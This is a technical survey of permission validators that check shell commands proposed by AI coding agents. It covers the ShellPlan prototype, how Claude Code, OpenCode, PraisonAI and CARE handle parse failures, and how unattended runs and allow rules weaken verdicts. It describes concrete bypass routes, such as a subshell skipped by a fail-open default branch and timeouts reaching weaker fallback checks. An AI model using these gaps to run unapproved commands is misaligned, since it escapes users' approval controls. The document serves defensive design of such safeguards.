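The argument holds however good parsers become, because testing can't show that a parser always agrees with bash. In the usual design, any disagreement can let an unapproved command run. If the validator executes its own tree, the same parsing mistake gives a wrong result, but only from commands that the policy allowed. For example, tree-sitter-bash misreads the escaped spaces in `echo 1 \ 2 \ 3`. A program that executed that tree would only print the numbers with the wrong spacing.

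*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes another agent with the usual design, in addition to the eight in Li's study. It checks a command against its permissions and then runs it through `/bin/sh -c`.

Li's prototype, ShellPlan, is the most developed version of this alternative. The evidence for it comes from a preprint by Li alone, who also designed, built and tested the system. Li plans to release the code and full proofs after the paper is published and the disclosure period ends, so other researchers can't yet reproduce the results.

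### From text to a typed plan

ShellPlan either compiles a command into a plan or escalates it. Plans have this grammar, in which the plain vertical bars separate alternatives:

*P* ::= *c* | *P* `;` *P* | *P* `&&` *P* | *P* `||` *P* | *P* `|` *P*

*c* ::= ⟨*A*, *w*₀ *w*₁ … *wₙ*, *R*⟩

A plan is a simple command or two plans joined by an operator. In a simple command, *A* holds the variable assignments, *w*₀ is the program's name, the other words are its arguments, and *R* lists the redirections in order. The program's name must be fixed text, but the arguments can also contain variables, filename patterns and command substitutions. Each command substitution contains a smaller plan. The plan is typed, meaning that it records what kind of element each part is, so it distinguishes the pattern `*.py` from the quoted text `"*.py"`.

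Codex accepts the same four operators but no variables or substitutions. ShellPlan can accept them because it expands them itself and has the results before it starts a program. Its grammar doesn't include loops, conditionals, functions or subshells. ShellPlan also escalates `cd` and several common shorthands, including `~` for the home directory and `{a,b}` for a list of alternatives.

ShellPlan then checks every command in the plan, including those inside substitutions. It authorizes the plan only if all of these conditions hold:

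1. The policy allows the program, which must not be an interpreter, such as `python`, or a program that passes its arguments to another one, such as `xargs`.
2. If ShellPlan has a specification for the program, the arguments fit it.
3. Any assignments in front of the command set only approved variables for language, time zone or display.
4. Input redirections read from the project or `/dev/null`, the Unix device that discards whatever a program writes to it. Output redirections go only to `/dev/null`, unless the policy permits writing to ordinary project files.
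5. No command running alongside `git` in a pipeline writes a file or lacks a specification.

The condition about `git` prevents another command in the same pipeline from changing the repository's settings after ShellPlan inspects them, which it does just before starting `git`.

### A list of permitted forms for each program

Specifications cover 20 programs, among them `cat`, `grep`, `sort`, `find` and six read-only subcommands of `git`. They list the permitted options, which of these take a value, and how many other arguments the program accepts. ShellPlan escalates everything else, including `sort -o`, which is not permitted because it writes to a file. Like Codex's list of accepted syntax, a specification excludes anything added later.

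To apply a specification, ShellPlan has to parse options the way the program does. `grep -rn` combines the options `-r` and `-n`, but in `head -n5` the `5` is the value of `-n`. ShellPlan follows the conventions of the GNU versions of these programs.

ShellPlan takes extra precautions with `sed` and `git`. A `sed` script can edit text, but it can also write files or start programs, so ShellPlan tests the script in `sed`'s restricted mode and then runs the command in that mode. `git` reads settings from the repository, and some of these settings name other programs to start. Before each `git` command, ShellPlan runs fixed read-only queries, which Li calls probes, and continues only if every setting it finds is on an approved list.

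### One pipeline from text to processes

An agent looking for unfinished work in a Python project might propose this line, which lists the first five mentions of `TODO` and discards error messages:

`grep -n TODO *.py 2> /dev/null | head -n 5`

ShellPlan's grammar gives this plan:

```
pipeline
├── command
│   ├── assignments    none
│   ├── words          grep   -n   TODO   pattern(*.py)
│   └── redirections   descriptor 2 → /dev/null
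└── command
    ├── assignments    none
    ├── words          head   -n   5
    └── redirections   none
```

Under a read-only policy that allows `grep` and `head`, ShellPlan checks both commands against their specifications and accepts the redirection to `/dev/null`. It does this without determining which files `*.py` will match.

After authorizing the plan, ShellPlan expands the pattern. If the project contains `api.py` and `cli.py`, the arguments of `grep` become `-n`, `TODO`, `api.py` and `cli.py`. ShellPlan checks this final list against the specification and the deny rules again, because a file name can look like an option. For example, `grep` would parse the file name `-notes.py` as a group of options, and the earlier check couldn't catch this because it ran before the expansion. ShellPlan also stops if the value of an unquoted variable contains pattern characters.

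It then finds the two program files and confirms that both are outside the project, so a file named `grep` in the repository can't take the real program's place. Finally, it connects the pipe and starts the programs with `execve`, the system call that runs a program file with a given argument list:

```
/usr/bin/grep   ["grep", "-n", "TODO", "api.py", "cli.py"]
/usr/bin/head   ["head", "-n", "5"]
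```

Bash would start the same programs with the same arguments, but only after reading the text itself.

ShellPlan expands and rechecks each command in a line joined by `&&` only when it reaches that command, so the check reflects any changes that earlier commands made. ShellPlan can therefore stop partway through a plan it has authorized.

### What Li proves

Li proves two theorems about ShellPlan. One, the single-interpretation theorem, concerns what ShellPlan itself starts. If the text doesn't compile or the plan fails authorization, the only processes ShellPlan may start are probes, and it opens none of the files in the text's redirections. If the plan passes, every process that ShellPlan starts directly is either a probe or a command from the plan that has passed its recheck, and no part of the text goes to a shell.

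Li proves the claim for a formal model of ShellPlan, by induction on the height of the plan. A command substitution always contains a smaller plan, so if the claim holds for all smaller plans, it also holds for the plan that contains them. Because the proof is about the model, the result applies to the program only as far as the code matches the model.

This theorem doesn't cover what a program does after it starts. If the policy allows `npm test`, ShellPlan starts `npm` directly, and `npm` then runs the project's test script, usually through a shell.

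The effect-containment theorem covers such effects, but only for plans in which every program has a specification. It limits both processes and files:

- Every process is a command from the plan, a probe, or a helper program that trusted configuration calls for.
- Apart from files that those helpers write, every written file is a permitted redirection target, a temporary file from `sort`, or the repository's index, which `git status` and `git diff` sometimes refresh.

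Li assumes that the environment variables the agent inherits, and all programs and configuration outside the project, are trustworthy. An attacker may control the project's files and any text the agent reads, but nothing else. Li also assumes that each program behaves as its specification describes.

Li tested parts of the assumption about program behavior. ShellPlan matched the real programs on whether each of 1,213 options takes the next word as its value, although an earlier round had found nine mismatches. In 765 runs with approved repository settings, `git` never started an unexpected program. These tests used particular GNU versions on Linux, and macOS comes with different versions of several of these programs, so the audit would need repeating there.

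The theorem also leaves out confidentiality, because it limits what a plan can write and which programs it can start but not what it can read. An allowed `cat` could still print a private file from outside the project. The theorem doesn't cover test runners either. When Li also allowed `pytest`, a Python test runner, on a set of real agent sessions, 44 of 398 admitted commands had effects that the read-only policy prohibits, all caused by `pytest`. An agent that can't run tests isn't much use for fixing bugs, so users will permit some programs that the theorem doesn't cover.

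### Agreement with bash and coverage of real sessions

Li compared ShellPlan with bash on commands from 60 recorded agent sessions. Li froze the code and wrote down the predictions before the comparison, which makes it harder to tune the system to the test. Forty-eight of the sessions came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues from GitHub projects, and 12 came from OpenHands, an open-source agent platform.

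In the SWE-bench sessions, all 343 compared commands produced exactly the same output, error messages and exit status as in bash. With a sample this size, the true mismatch rate could still be about 1%. The sample also includes only commands that ShellPlan admitted, which tend to be the simpler ones.

ShellPlan admitted 343 of the 456 read-only steps in those sessions, or 75.2%. (This count equals the number of comparisons by coincidence.) Codex's validator admitted 73.0% of the same steps, so ShellPlan's guarantees don't come from rejecting more read-only steps.

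On the OpenHands sessions, it admitted none of the 108 read-only steps. Every command there began by changing to the project directory with `cd`, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Across both sets, `cd` and the line-numbering tool `nl`, which the policy didn't list, accounted for 198 of 221 read-only escalations. If support for these two removed all 198, coverage would rise from 343 to 541 of 564 steps. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of these commands may contain other unsupported forms.

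Adding `nl` requires one more specification, but for `cd`, the compiler has to track the current directory and interpret later paths from there. Developers can also avoid this problem by starting every command in the right directory. The agent described in *FailureMem* (2026) blocks `cd` and runs each command from the repository's top directory, so the model writes paths relative to that directory.

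Inspection is only part of an agent's work. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counts 153,496 commands that agents used to act on a system. Here-documents that write files made up 29.2% of them, and Python runs 21.2%. Under a read-only policy, ShellPlan doesn't admit file writes, and it escalates interpreters under any policy. Even with writing enabled, it admitted only 2 to 4 of 20 test commands that changed ordinary project files. For now, the method works better when an agent is reading code than when it is changing it.

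A larger test turned up a difference in meaning. ShellPlan admitted 434 of 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, and 407 of those matched bash exactly. Most of the rest varied between runs, exceeded an output limit or stopped with an explicit refusal. The one real mismatch was this harmless line:

`echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)`

In bash, the `cat` inside the substitution reads from the pipe, so the line prints `test=hello world`. ShellPlan gives `cat` an empty input and prints `test=`. The two also differ when the name of the inherited working directory begins with two slashes, because `pwd` prints both slashes in bash but only one in ShellPlan.

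Neither mismatch allows anything the policy forbids to run, but the agent gets no error message about the missing text, so it may conclude that the data it was looking for doesn't exist and act on that.

### Effects on finished tasks and speed

Li also gave ten language models ten harmless tasks each, with and without ShellPlan. Six were standard development tasks. The other four asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, to test how the models would respond. No person was available to approve escalated commands, so they failed. The model could then rewrite the command or use a tool for reading files.

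| Models | Tasks | Completed without a validator | Completed with ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | Standard | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Six frontier models | Unsupported syntax | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Four smaller models | Standard | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Four smaller models | Unsupported syntax | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| All ten | All | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

Smaller models lost 15 of the 19 tasks, and 15 of the 19 also asked for unsupported syntax. The loss on standard tasks was four out of 53, which is small enough to be chance. An agent's losses in ordinary use would therefore depend on how often it needs the unsupported syntax and how well its model can rephrase a command. ShellPlan escalated something in 54 harmless runs, and the models still completed the task in 36 of them, 27 by rewriting a shell command.

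ShellPlan's checks add little delay. In tasks with at least one shell command, they took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task. A remote language model took about six seconds to judge the same kind of commands.

ShellPlan can also work with an existing agent. Li turned off the built-in shell of an unmodified copy of Codex and supplied ShellPlan as an external tool. In 23 monitored runs, every process that the tool started matched either a logged command or a probe. However, the tool ran outside Codex's own sandbox, so a team that copied this setup would have to provide another sandbox. ShellPlan also covers only the commands that the model sends to it, so it has no control over the `git` call that Codex itself makes at startup.

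### The cost of maintaining a second shell

The main objection to this approach is that the validator's developers have to write a shell and keep its behavior consistent with bash's, because the validator must expand words, connect pipes and open files itself. Shells are hard to write correctly. Greenberg and Blatt note that the POSIX definition of the shell language is 98 pages long. Expansion alone has four stages with seven components, and it can involve executing commands, which requires more expansion. While building Smoosh, they found numerous bugs in established shells, including bash and dash, as well as in the POSIX specification and its test suite.

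ShellPlan's history supports the objection. In a first review, Li found 15 underlying faults, eight of them security problems. A second review of the revised code found 18 more, including six security problems. The third found the `pwd` mismatch and a remaining gap in the protection of `git`'s internal files. ShellPlan failed to recognize one unusual arrangement of those files and allowed changes to them, though only under policies that permit writing. Each review examined a version that Li had already corrected, so a team starting from scratch should expect a similar amount of repair work.

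Smoosh also shows that the job is manageable. Two people wrote it, the core of its execution rules takes 1,034 lines, and it followed the POSIX standard more closely than the seven shells they compared it with. ShellPlan has an easier task because, unlike a general-purpose shell, it can refuse any construct its developers haven't implemented.

Implementing more of the language takes more work. *just-bash*, a bash interpreter written in TypeScript for agents, supports a broad range of bash syntax and common Unix commands on a simulated file system. It interprets the text itself instead of passing it to the real bash. Its developers still label it beta software.

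The objection is therefore mainly about effort and reliability. A fault in ShellPlan's parsing or expansion usually gives the agent a wrong answer, but a fault in its authorization or file checks can still cause harm, as the gap around `git`'s files shows. There is also a problem with escalated commands. If a person approves one and the agent passes it to bash, the approval again depends on an interpretation other than bash's, this time the person's.

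### Other ways to avoid a separate reading

An agent could avoid much shell syntax by proposing structured actions instead of text. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a validator that checks a typed action, which names an operation and the files it affects. Approval produces a single-use credential tied to the exact argument list, the files and their contents, so a changed request fails. The validator can also accept command text, but it leaves pipelines and command substitutions undecided. ShellPlan's grammar, by contrast, includes lines such as `git log --oneline | head -5`. Existing agents write shell text, so they would have to change to get the full benefit of structured actions.

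OpenAI has taken the opposite approach in an experimental tool for Codex, where only bash parses the command. A modified bash interrupts every `execve` call, and a server decides whether the program may start. The server has the full path of the program file, so it's clear whether `ls` means the usual program, an alias or another file of the same name. Loops, functions and `cd` work normally, because bash interprets them.

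However, Bash doesn't call `execve` for builtins or redirections, so no rule applies when it runs `echo done > status.txt`. Only the sandbox can limit where that command writes. Allow rules also remove the sandbox, as they do elsewhere in Codex, whereas ShellPlan never changes it.

The modified bash also checks each program only when it is about to start, by which time earlier parts of the command may have run. Suppose a user has allowed `rm -r dist` and forbidden `npm run build`, and the agent proposes `rm -r dist && npm run build`. The modified bash deletes the old build and then blocks the new one. ShellPlan checks the whole plan before starting any program, so it would reject this command before the old build was deleted.

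## What validators do with syntax they do not recognize

Every validator sometimes receives a command it can't fully interpret. The outcome then depends on error-handling code that ordinary commands such as `npm test` rarely trigger, so a bug there can go unnoticed for a long time.

### Five ways to lose part of a command

| Event | What the validator has | What failing closed requires |
|---|---|---|
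| The parser fails | An exception, or no tree | Catch the failure and return ask or deny |
| The tree contains an error | A tree with its error flag set | Check the flag at the root before using any command in the tree |
| A node type is unknown | A clean tree with an unfamiliar label | Stop at that node and return ask |
| Parsing reaches a time or size limit | No tree, or part of one | Discard any partial result and return ask |
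| The parser isn't installed | A loading error for every command | Refuse to start, or ask about every command |

To keep the agent working, a developer might catch the exception bashlex raises when it can't parse a line, and continue with an empty list of commands. A validator that then uses Python's `all` to check that the rules allow every command would approve the line, because `all` returns true for an empty list.

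Tree-sitter's `is_error` is true only if a node is itself an ERROR node, while `has_error` is also true if there is an error anywhere inside the node. The *longline* source code on docs.rs applies `is_error` to the root of the tree. A tree with an error further down passes this check, so longline relies on later code to handle the error. That code labels fragments left over from error recovery as unsafe when they appear in arguments.

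Parsers need limits because deeply nested text can take a long time to parse. According to *How Claude Code Defends Against Bash Injection*, Claude Code stops parsing after 50 milliseconds or 50,000 nodes. The tree for `npm test && git status` has 11 nodes, so ordinary commands stay far below the node limit. A command can pass a time limit on an idle laptop and fail it on a busy build server, while a limit on nodes or characters gives the same result on both.

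The first four events depend on the command text, so anyone who can influence what the agent proposes may be able to cause them. A validator should therefore never respond to them with a weaker check than usual. A fallback is easier to defend when the parser isn't installed, because command text can't cause that.

### The default branch

This function collects the simple commands from a syntax tree:

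```
collect(node):
    if node.type is "command":
        return [node]
    if node.type is an operator:
        return []
    if node.type is "program", "list" or "pipeline":
        return collect(child) for every child, joined
    otherwise:
        return []
```

The validator compares each collected command with the rules and approves the line if they allow all of them. Suppose the user has allowed only `git status`, and the agent proposes this line:

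`git status && (cd packages/api && npm test)`

The parentheses produce a `subshell` node, which the function doesn't recognize. The function fails open because its last branch returns an empty list for such a node. The validator therefore checks only `git status` and approves the whole line, so `cd` and `npm test` run even though no rule allows them.

Changing the last branch makes it fail closed:

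```
    otherwise:
        stop and return "ask"
```

The subshell now triggers a prompt. This is the simplest form of the accepted-node rule. The code that reads a command's words needs the same kind of branch, because `collect` doesn't look inside a `command` node.

A validator could also search the unknown node and apply deny rules to `cd` and `npm test`. But it may have missed other commands, so it should still ask for approval.

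The default branch also determines what happens when a grammar update adds a node type. Suppose a version of tree-sitter-bash doesn't support `${ date; }` and marks it as an error, so any validator that checks the error flag prompts the user. A later version gives the form its own node type, and the error disappears. A validator that skips unknown nodes now ignores the nested command and approves a line it used to prompt about, while one that stops at unknown nodes keeps prompting until its developers add support.

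Neither branch helps if an update extends an existing type, for example by labeling more kinds of text as `word`. Developers can find new types automatically by comparing the grammar's published list with their own each time they build the validator. To find changes in what an existing type covers, they need tests on real commands.

The *bash-ast* library takes the strict approach, and its conversion fails with an error at an unrecognized node type. A program that uses the library can still mishandle the error, for instance by treating it as an empty script.

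### Fallbacks in current validators

| Validator | Version described | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| bash-ast | 0.8.21 | Unknown node type | Error for the calling program to handle |
| longline | 0.15.3 | Root of the tree is an error | Keeps the text as an opaque item |
| Claude Code | April 2026 or earlier | Unknown node type, 50 ms or 50,000 nodes | Ask |
| Claude Code | April 2026 or earlier | Parser unavailable | Older checks based on regular expressions |
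| OpenCode | November 2026 | Malformed syntax, or dynamic code it can't analyze | Error; the command doesn't run |
| PraisonAI | Undated | Any parse failure | Older matching of the whole command |
| CARE | 2026 preprint | Parse failure | Deny if a high-risk word is present; otherwise continue scoring |

longline's parsing code doesn't assign a verdict to opaque items. A comment in docs.rs states that an empty item, such as a shell comment, evaluates to allow, but the definition of an opaque item has no such note, so the outcome depends on the code that applies the policy. Anyone adopting longline should give it a deliberately broken line, such as a `git commit` with an unclosed quotation mark, and confirm that it doesn't approve the line. One detail is reassuring: longline classifies an empty string as opaque, so missing text doesn't count as harmless.

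Claude Code falls back to its older checks only when the parser is unavailable, not when a command is too complex. According to *How Claude Code Defends Against Bash Injection*, the developers deliberately classify timeouts as "too-complex". The older validator lacks some of the newer checks, so if timeouts triggered the fallback, an attacker could reach the weaker validator with a command that is slow to parse.

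Anthropic makes a similar distinction for the language model that reviews actions in auto mode. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a documentation page from November 2026, describes a server-side review. If the server doesn't review a session at all, Claude Code generally falls back to sending its own requests to a reviewing model. If the server reviews the session but returns no verdict for one action, Claude Code denies that action. On 6 November, Anthropic removed the fallback for some sessions with telemetry or feature flags turned off. In those sessions, Claude Code now either asks about an action the server can't check or denies it.

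When PraisonAI cannot parse a command, it treats the command as a single operation and applies the matching rules it used before it had a parser. The fallback weakens no rule compared with that earlier version, which is PraisonAI's reason for using it, but it is weaker than the current normal check. Users now expect a deny rule for `git push` to cover pushes anywhere on a line. After a parse failure, the rule would find a push only at the start, and an allow rule for all `git` commands would match any unparseable line that begins with `git`. PraisonAI could keep the old matching for deny rules and return `ask` in every other case.

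CARE has a stronger reason not to refuse every command that fails to parse. Its refusals are final because no person takes part, so a strict rule would block harmless commands that bashlex can't parse. But if a command fails to parse and contains no high-risk word, CARE computes its other scores from the unparsed text, and an unrecognized program can still score low enough to run. CARE is stricter with its language model, and always denies the command if it can't interpret the model's answer.

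Liu and colleagues state that CARE denied the unparseable commands in their test of 65 dangerous bash commands, but their figures leave some doubt. About seven commands failed to parse, and CARE detected 89% of the 65, leaving about seven undetected. When the researchers wrapped the same commands for zsh, all of them parsed and CARE detected every one. The unparseable commands may therefore be the ones CARE missed, or the table may count a parse failure as neither a detection nor an approval. Because all 65 commands were dangerous, the test can't measure how many harmless commands a stricter rule would block.

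When OpenCode's scanner can't analyze a command, OpenCode returns an error, whereas Claude Code asks the user. Returning an error protects users who approve prompts without reading them, and the agent can try a simpler command. But the user can't approve the original command even if it is harmless. OpenCode is less strict about directories. If its scanner can't determine where a `cd` leads, OpenCode applies no extra restriction.

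### When a later step reverses the verdict

A validator's verdict usually passes through several more steps, such as saved approvals, hooks and permission modes, before the agent acts on it. In one product Li tested, a user's allow rule could override a requirement to ask the user for approval.

To prevent this, developers can require later steps only to tighten a verdict. With the order allow < ask < deny, a later step *f* is safe if

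*f*(*v*) ≥ *v* for every verdict *v*.

One type of organizational policy in OpenCode meets this condition. It runs after all other rules and saved approvals, and it can change "allow" or "ask" to "deny" but can never grant access.

Saved approvals can't meet the condition, because their purpose is to turn ask into allow. A validator can handle them by recording why it is asking. If no rule covers `git log`, a saved approval for `git log` is enough to allow it. If the validator couldn't read the line, the approval is irrelevant, because the line may contain more than `git log`. The second kind of question should therefore rank above the first, and only a person who sees the complete line should be able to answer it.

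On 6 November, Anthropic tightened Claude Code's ask rules by stopping several settings from skipping a prompt that an ask rule requires for one of Claude Code's monitoring tools. Three days later, it loosened them by exempting tool calls made by mods, which are extensions to Claude Code, from all permission prompts, including those that users' own ask rules require. Deny rules still apply to mods, so a deny rule is the safer choice for a command that must never run.

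A validator that runs as a separate program, like runok or longline, also depends on how the agent handles a missing verdict, such as when the validator crashes. In early November, Anthropic added an option to its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, that blocks an action when a hook callback fails. Without the option, the action runs. Barbaste and colleagues describe stricter defaults in two other products. OpenHands combines several risk checks and treats a failed check as a high-risk result. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewing model, and it withholds approval if the model times out or gives a malformed answer.

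### Runs with nobody to answer

In an unattended run, such as a scheduled job or an automated build, a question has to end in approval, rejection or a wait:

| Agent | What happens when a shell command needs approval |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Denies it, unless an allow rule, hook or other program approves it |
| Aider | Rejects it, even with the option that answers yes to other questions |
| Continue | Runs shell commands without asking by default |
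| Snowflake's agent | Waits for an answer |
| OpenCode | Rejected it in July 2026; sources differ for November |

The Claude Code entry applies to runs with its `-p` option or the Agent SDK when the user hasn't chosen a permission mode. According to Anthropic, some of these runs could start in auto mode instead before version 2.1.302. The entry for Aider, a terminal coding agent, comes from openoxide, an independent analysis of Aider's source code. The Continue entry comes from Li.

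Waiting for approval is safe but can leave a task idle all night. Snowflake's *Permission modes* says that a scheduled task will stall at a prompt, but that this is safer than approving everything. It recommends running a new task once by hand and approving the tools it needs, so that later runs continue without prompts. Rejecting a command instead lets the agent try something else. Since 6 November, Claude Code has had a setting that extends this to ordinary terminal sessions by denying any action that would otherwise wait for an answer and letting the agent continue.

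A validator whose default branch asks the user about unknown syntax has, in effect, an allowlist of the syntax it recognizes. Automatic approval removes that protection by turning every "ask" into "allow". Only the deny rules remain, and they can't match a command that the validator failed to find.

Some products keep a few protections even then. Barbaste and colleagues report that Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, still blocks twelve patterns of catastrophic commands, such as formatting a disk, in the mode that approves everything else. Hermes also fixes the mode at startup, so nothing the agent reads later can change it.

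OpenCode's own material helps to settle whether its unattended runs reject requests, as Barbaste and colleagues found in July 2026, or allow them, as Li found in November. Three sources support the earlier finding:

- A pull request to OpenCode (2026) from February describes code in the file `run.ts` that rejected every permission request, and proposes approving them instead.
- In July, the preview documentation for version 2 stated that OpenCode rejected requests in unattended runs unless the user added the option `--auto`.
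- In November, the version 1 reference, OpenCode's *CLI*, still described `--auto` as approving whatever the user hasn't explicitly denied. An option like this would serve little purpose if approval were already the default.

In the November documentation for version 2, OpenCode no longer promises rejection and says each non-interactive client must decide how to handle approval requests. This is consistent with Li's finding, so the default probably changed between July and November.

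Users who rely on ask rules to stop an unattended run can test their version of OpenCode by setting `git status` to ask, starting an unattended run that uses it, and checking whether the command ran. A deny rule is more reliable for a command that must not run unattended, because OpenCode enforces deny rules under either behavior.

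## What can be known about expansions, substitutions and redirections before the command runs

A validator can recognize every construct in `wc -l $files` and still be unable to determine which files the command will read, because the shell doesn't substitute the value of `files` until runtime. Some expansions depend only on the command's text, some depend on variables or files, and some require the shell to run another command first. Redirections and variable assignments can also have effects that a rule based on the program's name doesn't cover.

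### Bash's expansions in order

Bash expands a command after splitting the text into tokens. The table follows the order in GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*:

| Expansion | Example | What determines the result | Words it produces from one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brace | `config.{json,bak}` | The text | One or more |
| Tilde | `~/notes.txt` | The variable `HOME`, or the system's user accounts | One |
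| Parameter | `$HOME` | Variables, and sometimes a nested command | One, before splitting |
| Arithmetic | `$((n + 1))` | Variables, and sometimes a nested command | One number |
| Command substitution | `$(date)` | The output of a command the shell has to run | One, before splitting |
| Word splitting | the value of `$files` | The value, and the separators listed in the variable `IFS` | None or more |
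| Filename (or pathname) | `*.py` | The files present, and the shell's options | Usually one or more |
| Quote removal | `"fix lint"` | The text | One |

Bash performs the four kinds from tilde expansion to command substitution together, from left to right.

A validator that expands words itself must follow this order. The tutorial chapter *3.4. Shell expansion* describes brace expansion as strictly textual, and bash finishes it before looking up any variable. If `n` is 3, `echo {1..$n}` prints `{1..3}`, not three numbers. The validator must also follow the rules of the shell that will run the command. Greenberg and Blatt's POSIX list does not include brace expansion, and dash passes `config.{json,bak}` to the program unchanged.

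Most parameter expansions only look up a value, but some do more. For example, `${BRANCH:-$(git branch --show-current)}` runs `git` if `BRANCH` is unset or empty. Arithmetic expansion can change a variable. In one of Greenberg and Blatt's examples, `y` starts at 42 and `x` is 5, so `echo $((y += x))` prints 47 and sets `y` to 47.

Filename expansion depends on which files exist when bash reaches the command. In `npm run build && ls dist/*.js`, the build may create files that match the pattern, so a validator that looked for them beforehand could get the wrong list. If no file matches, bash normally passes the pattern on unchanged, according to Arch Linux's copy of the bash manual page. With `nullglob` set, bash removes the pattern, and with `failglob` set, it doesn't run the command.

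The following command counts lines in several files:

`wc -l src/{api,cli}.py $extra *.md`

Suppose `extra` holds `setup.py conftest.py` and the directory contains `CHANGES.md` and `README.md`. The word list then grows as follows:

| After | Words following `wc -l` | Total words |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | `src/{api,cli}.py`, `$extra`, `*.md` | 5 |
| Brace expansion | `src/api.py`, `src/cli.py`, `$extra`, `*.md` | 6 |
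| Parameter expansion | `src/api.py`, `src/cli.py`, `setup.py conftest.py`, `*.md` | 6 |
| Word splitting | `src/api.py`, `src/cli.py`, `setup.py`, `conftest.py`, `*.md` | 7 |
| Filename expansion | `src/api.py`, `src/cli.py`, `setup.py`, `conftest.py`, `CHANGES.md`, `README.md` | 8 |

A validator that has only the text can get no further than the second row. If `extra` were empty, bash would drop that word and `wc` would receive six words in total.

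Double quotes remove some of this uncertainty. `"$extra"` produces exactly one word, even when the variable is empty, and bash doesn't match it against file names. The main exceptions are `"$@"` and `"${files[@]}"`, which produce one word for each element of a list.

### Why a syntax tree can't hold the final arguments

Smoosh is Greenberg and Blatt's model of the POSIX shell. It separates expansion, which turns words into a list of strings, from evaluation, which runs commands. Each depends on the other, because the shell expands a simple command's words before evaluating it, but has to evaluate the command inside `$(...)` to expand a word that contains it.

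For `echo $(date)`, Greenberg and Blatt's rules work like this:

1. The shell creates a pipe.
2. It starts a subshell that runs `date` and sends the output into the pipe.
3. It reads the pipe to the end and removes trailing newlines.
4. It waits for the subshell to finish and records the exit status.
5. It inserts the output into the word and continues with word splitting.

If σ is the shell's state, the two processes have roughly this form:

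*expand*(*words*, σ) = (*argv*, σ′)

*evaluate*(*command*, σ) = σ″

Expansion can assign variables or run commands, so it returns a new shell state as well as the arguments. A parser produces only *words*. To produce *argv*, it would need the current shell state σ and would sometimes have to run part of the command before the validator had approved it.

The tree's structure is more reliable than the words in it, which expansion can change. Bash parses the line before it expands variables, so it treats an operator in a variable's value as ordinary text. If `msg` holds `fix lint && tests`, then `echo $msg` prints those words and doesn't start a second command. A validator that parsed the line correctly can therefore rely on the commands, operators and redirections it found, except where a builtin such as `eval` parses its arguments as new shell text.

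### Four ways to handle an unknown word

For a simple command *c*, let *V*(*c*) be the set of all argument lists that its words could become. A validator may allow *c* only if

*rules*(*v*) = allow for every *v* ∈ *V*(*c*).

If the rules deny every list in the set, as a rule against pushes does for `git push origin "$b"`, the validator can deny the command without knowing which list will occur. If the rules give different results for different lists, the validator should ask.

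Codex doesn't split a script that contains a variable or a substitution, even `echo "$HOME"`. This prevents an unknown value from causing a wrong result, but it also means a missed approval when the value doesn't matter, as with `echo`, which only prints its arguments.

A validator can check a nested command but should treat its output as unknown. For `echo $(date)`, the parser in longline returns both `echo` and `date` and marks the argument as unsafe. The result identifies the programs that will run, but not what `echo` will print.

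Whether this is enough for an approval depends on the outer program. `wc -l $(git diff --name-only)` counts lines in changed files. `wc` has no option that writes a file or starts a program, so a read-only policy can accept it with any arguments. `sort` has an option that writes to a file, and a file name in the output of `git diff` might look like that option. An agent can prevent this by writing `sort -- $(git diff --name-only)`, because GNU `sort` treats every word after `--` as a file name.

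When a variable's values are written in the command, a validator can substitute them before checking it. In `for b in docs main; do git log -1 "$b"; done`, `b` takes the values `docs` and `main`, so the validator can check `git log -1 docs` and `git log -1 main` separately and approve the loop if the rules allow both.

The validator can read the value of `$HOME` from its own environment. That value is reliable only if the shell inherits the same environment, no startup file changes the variable, and nothing earlier on the line assigns it. A login shell reads the user's profile before running the command, and the profile can change `$HOME`.

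A validator that also executes the command, as ShellPlan does, can expand the words and check them again at run time. The rules then apply to the strings the program will receive. The validator still has to approve nested commands in advance, because it must run them to get their output.

### Unknown program names and paths

Installation scripts often contain a line like this:

`$SUDO make install`

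A script may run `$SUDO make`, where the variable holds `sudo` for an ordinary user and is empty for an administrator. According to the Bash Reference Manual's *Simple Command Expansion*, bash takes the first word remaining after expansion as the command name. Bash therefore runs `sudo` in the first case and `make` in the second, although the syntax tree is the same.

When the program name is unknown, *V*(*c*) can include any program, so "ask" is the only verdict that checking nested commands can justify. A deny rule doesn't help because it has no name to match. An unknown name is most dangerous in a validator that allows whatever its rules don't mention, so such a validator needs a separate rule that prompts the user whenever a program name contains an expansion. ShellPlan also requires a fixed program name, even though it could check the expanded one.

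Paths are often partly known. Consider three ways to delete build output:

- `rm -r "$out"` could delete any file or directory that the user has permission to delete.
- `rm -r "dist/$name"` can't produce an option or an absolute path, because the argument begins with `dist/`. But a value containing `..` can lead out of that directory, and an empty value selects all of it.
- `rm -r dist/$name` has no quotes, so a space in the value can split off a second path that doesn't begin with `dist/`.

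People also make mistakes of this kind. Greenberg and Blatt cite a script for the games platform Steam that wiped users' hard drives because its author misunderstood expansion.

Even when every part of a path is known, a path that appears to stay inside the project can lead outside it, because one of its directories may be a symbolic link. The validator has to resolve symbolic links as well as `..` before deciding where a path leads.

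The table gives the strongest verdict each response can justify:

| Response | Unknown argument | Unknown program name | Unknown path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the construct | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Check nested commands only | Allow if the program is acceptable with any arguments | Ask | Allow only if every path is acceptable |
| Substitute a known value | Apply the rules to that value | Apply the rules to that value | Apply the rules after resolving the path |
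| Expand and check at run time | Apply the rules to the final arguments | Apply the rules to the final name | Apply the rules after resolving the path |

### Redirections as separate file effects

Running `sort notes.txt > notes.txt` erases the file's contents instead of sorting them in place. According to GNU, `>` creates its target if the file doesn't exist and cuts it to zero length if it does. Bash does this before `sort` starts, so `sort` reads an empty file. A redirection can empty a file even when the program's name is misspelled and nothing runs.

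A rule for `sort` therefore shouldn't decide whether the redirection may happen. If a command *c* has redirections *r*₁ to *rₙ*, the validator needs a verdict for each of them and should apply the strictest:

*decision*(*c*) = max { *rules*(*argv*(*c*)), *files*(*r*₁), …, *files*(*rₙ*) }.

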